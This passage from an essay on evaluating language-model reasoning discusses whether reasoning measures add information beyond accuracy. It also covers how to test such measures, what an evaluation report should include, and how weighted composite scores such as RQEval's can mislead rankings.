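A measure that correlates with accuracy may be redundant because it responds only to whether answers are right. The two may also correlate because a sound method produces right answers and makes them robust and repeatable. In that case, the measure could still expose a model that gets right answers by a bad method. The correlation is the same under both explanations, so testing more models of the usual kind won't distinguish them.

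To check whether a measure of reasoning adds anything to accuracy, we can test it on models whose accuracy doesn't reflect the quality of their reasoning. One option is to train a copy of a model on the test answers until it has memorized them. Its accuracy rises while its method stays the same or gets worse, so a measure that rises as much as accuracy does is tracking the answers. Another option is to build two models with equal accuracy and different methods. For example, one could price pencils by the group, while the other subtracts 4 from the number of pencils and has only seen orders of 12. A useful measure should give the two models different scores without needing a test on 15 pencils, where their answers would differ.

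Later failures provide a more practical test. The evaluator records accuracy and the new measure for many models, waits for results on changed problems or in real use, and fits

later failure rate = a + b·accuracy + c·measure

The measure adds something to accuracy if this equation predicts failures better than accuracy alone does in models that were not used to fit it. Vafa and colleagues made a similar test by comparing probe scores with performance on new tasks, but one outlier among a handful of networks largely determined the result. A convincing test needs dozens of models from different developers, because closely related models tend to have the same faults.

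Even when adding a measure improves a prediction, it may only be compensating for sampling error in the accuracy score. An accuracy of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a second test of the same kind would also improve the prediction. A fair test therefore compares the new measure with additional accuracy questions that use the same resources. None of the studies above made this comparison across models, so it is unknown how much their measures would add.

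### What an evaluation report should contain

A reader can judge most of these problems if the report includes a few things that evaluators often leave out:

- accuracy on the original and changed problems, with the number of problems and runs, the margin of error and the worst result
- the exact formula for every other score, and what a trivial program would get, such as one that guesses, always answers A or writes a single sentence
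- each score's reliability and its correlation with accuracy, calculated separately for each benchmark
- scores for written reasoning split by right and wrong answers, and a statement of whether the judge saw the reference answer
- the model versions, sampling settings and length limits
- the raw responses, so that others can repair the scoring

Length limits can matter a great deal. Şenol and colleagues had to raise theirs from 256 to 1,024 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash because its hidden reasoning used up the tokens and cut off its responses.

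Many reports combine their scores into a weighted total, which makes it easy to rank models but hides what produced the ranking. With two equally weighted scores, a model that has 95% accuracy and mentions 25% of the hints it used gets a total of 60, as does a model that has 70% accuracy and mentions 50%. Someone who checks every answer might prefer the second model, while someone who never reads the traces would prefer the first.

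A total can also count accuracy several times. Four of RQEval's six scores rise and fall together, so equal weights give two thirds of the total to much the same thing. This is why the order hardly changed across the seven weightings in the revision, and six of them gave the same one. The seventh, meant for small devices, puts half the weight on efficiency and swapped two pairs of neighbors in the ranking, by margins of 0.005 and 0.001.

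The first preprint had reported a more dramatic change. DeepSeek-V3 ranked above GPT-4o-mini on accuracy but below it when the scores were weighted for legal work, and the researchers presented this as a warning against choosing models by accuracy. GPT-4o-mini led by 0.018 in the weighted total, and 0.017 of that came from the faulty consistency score. Readers can trace the reversal to that score only because the preprint also printed the six scores separately.
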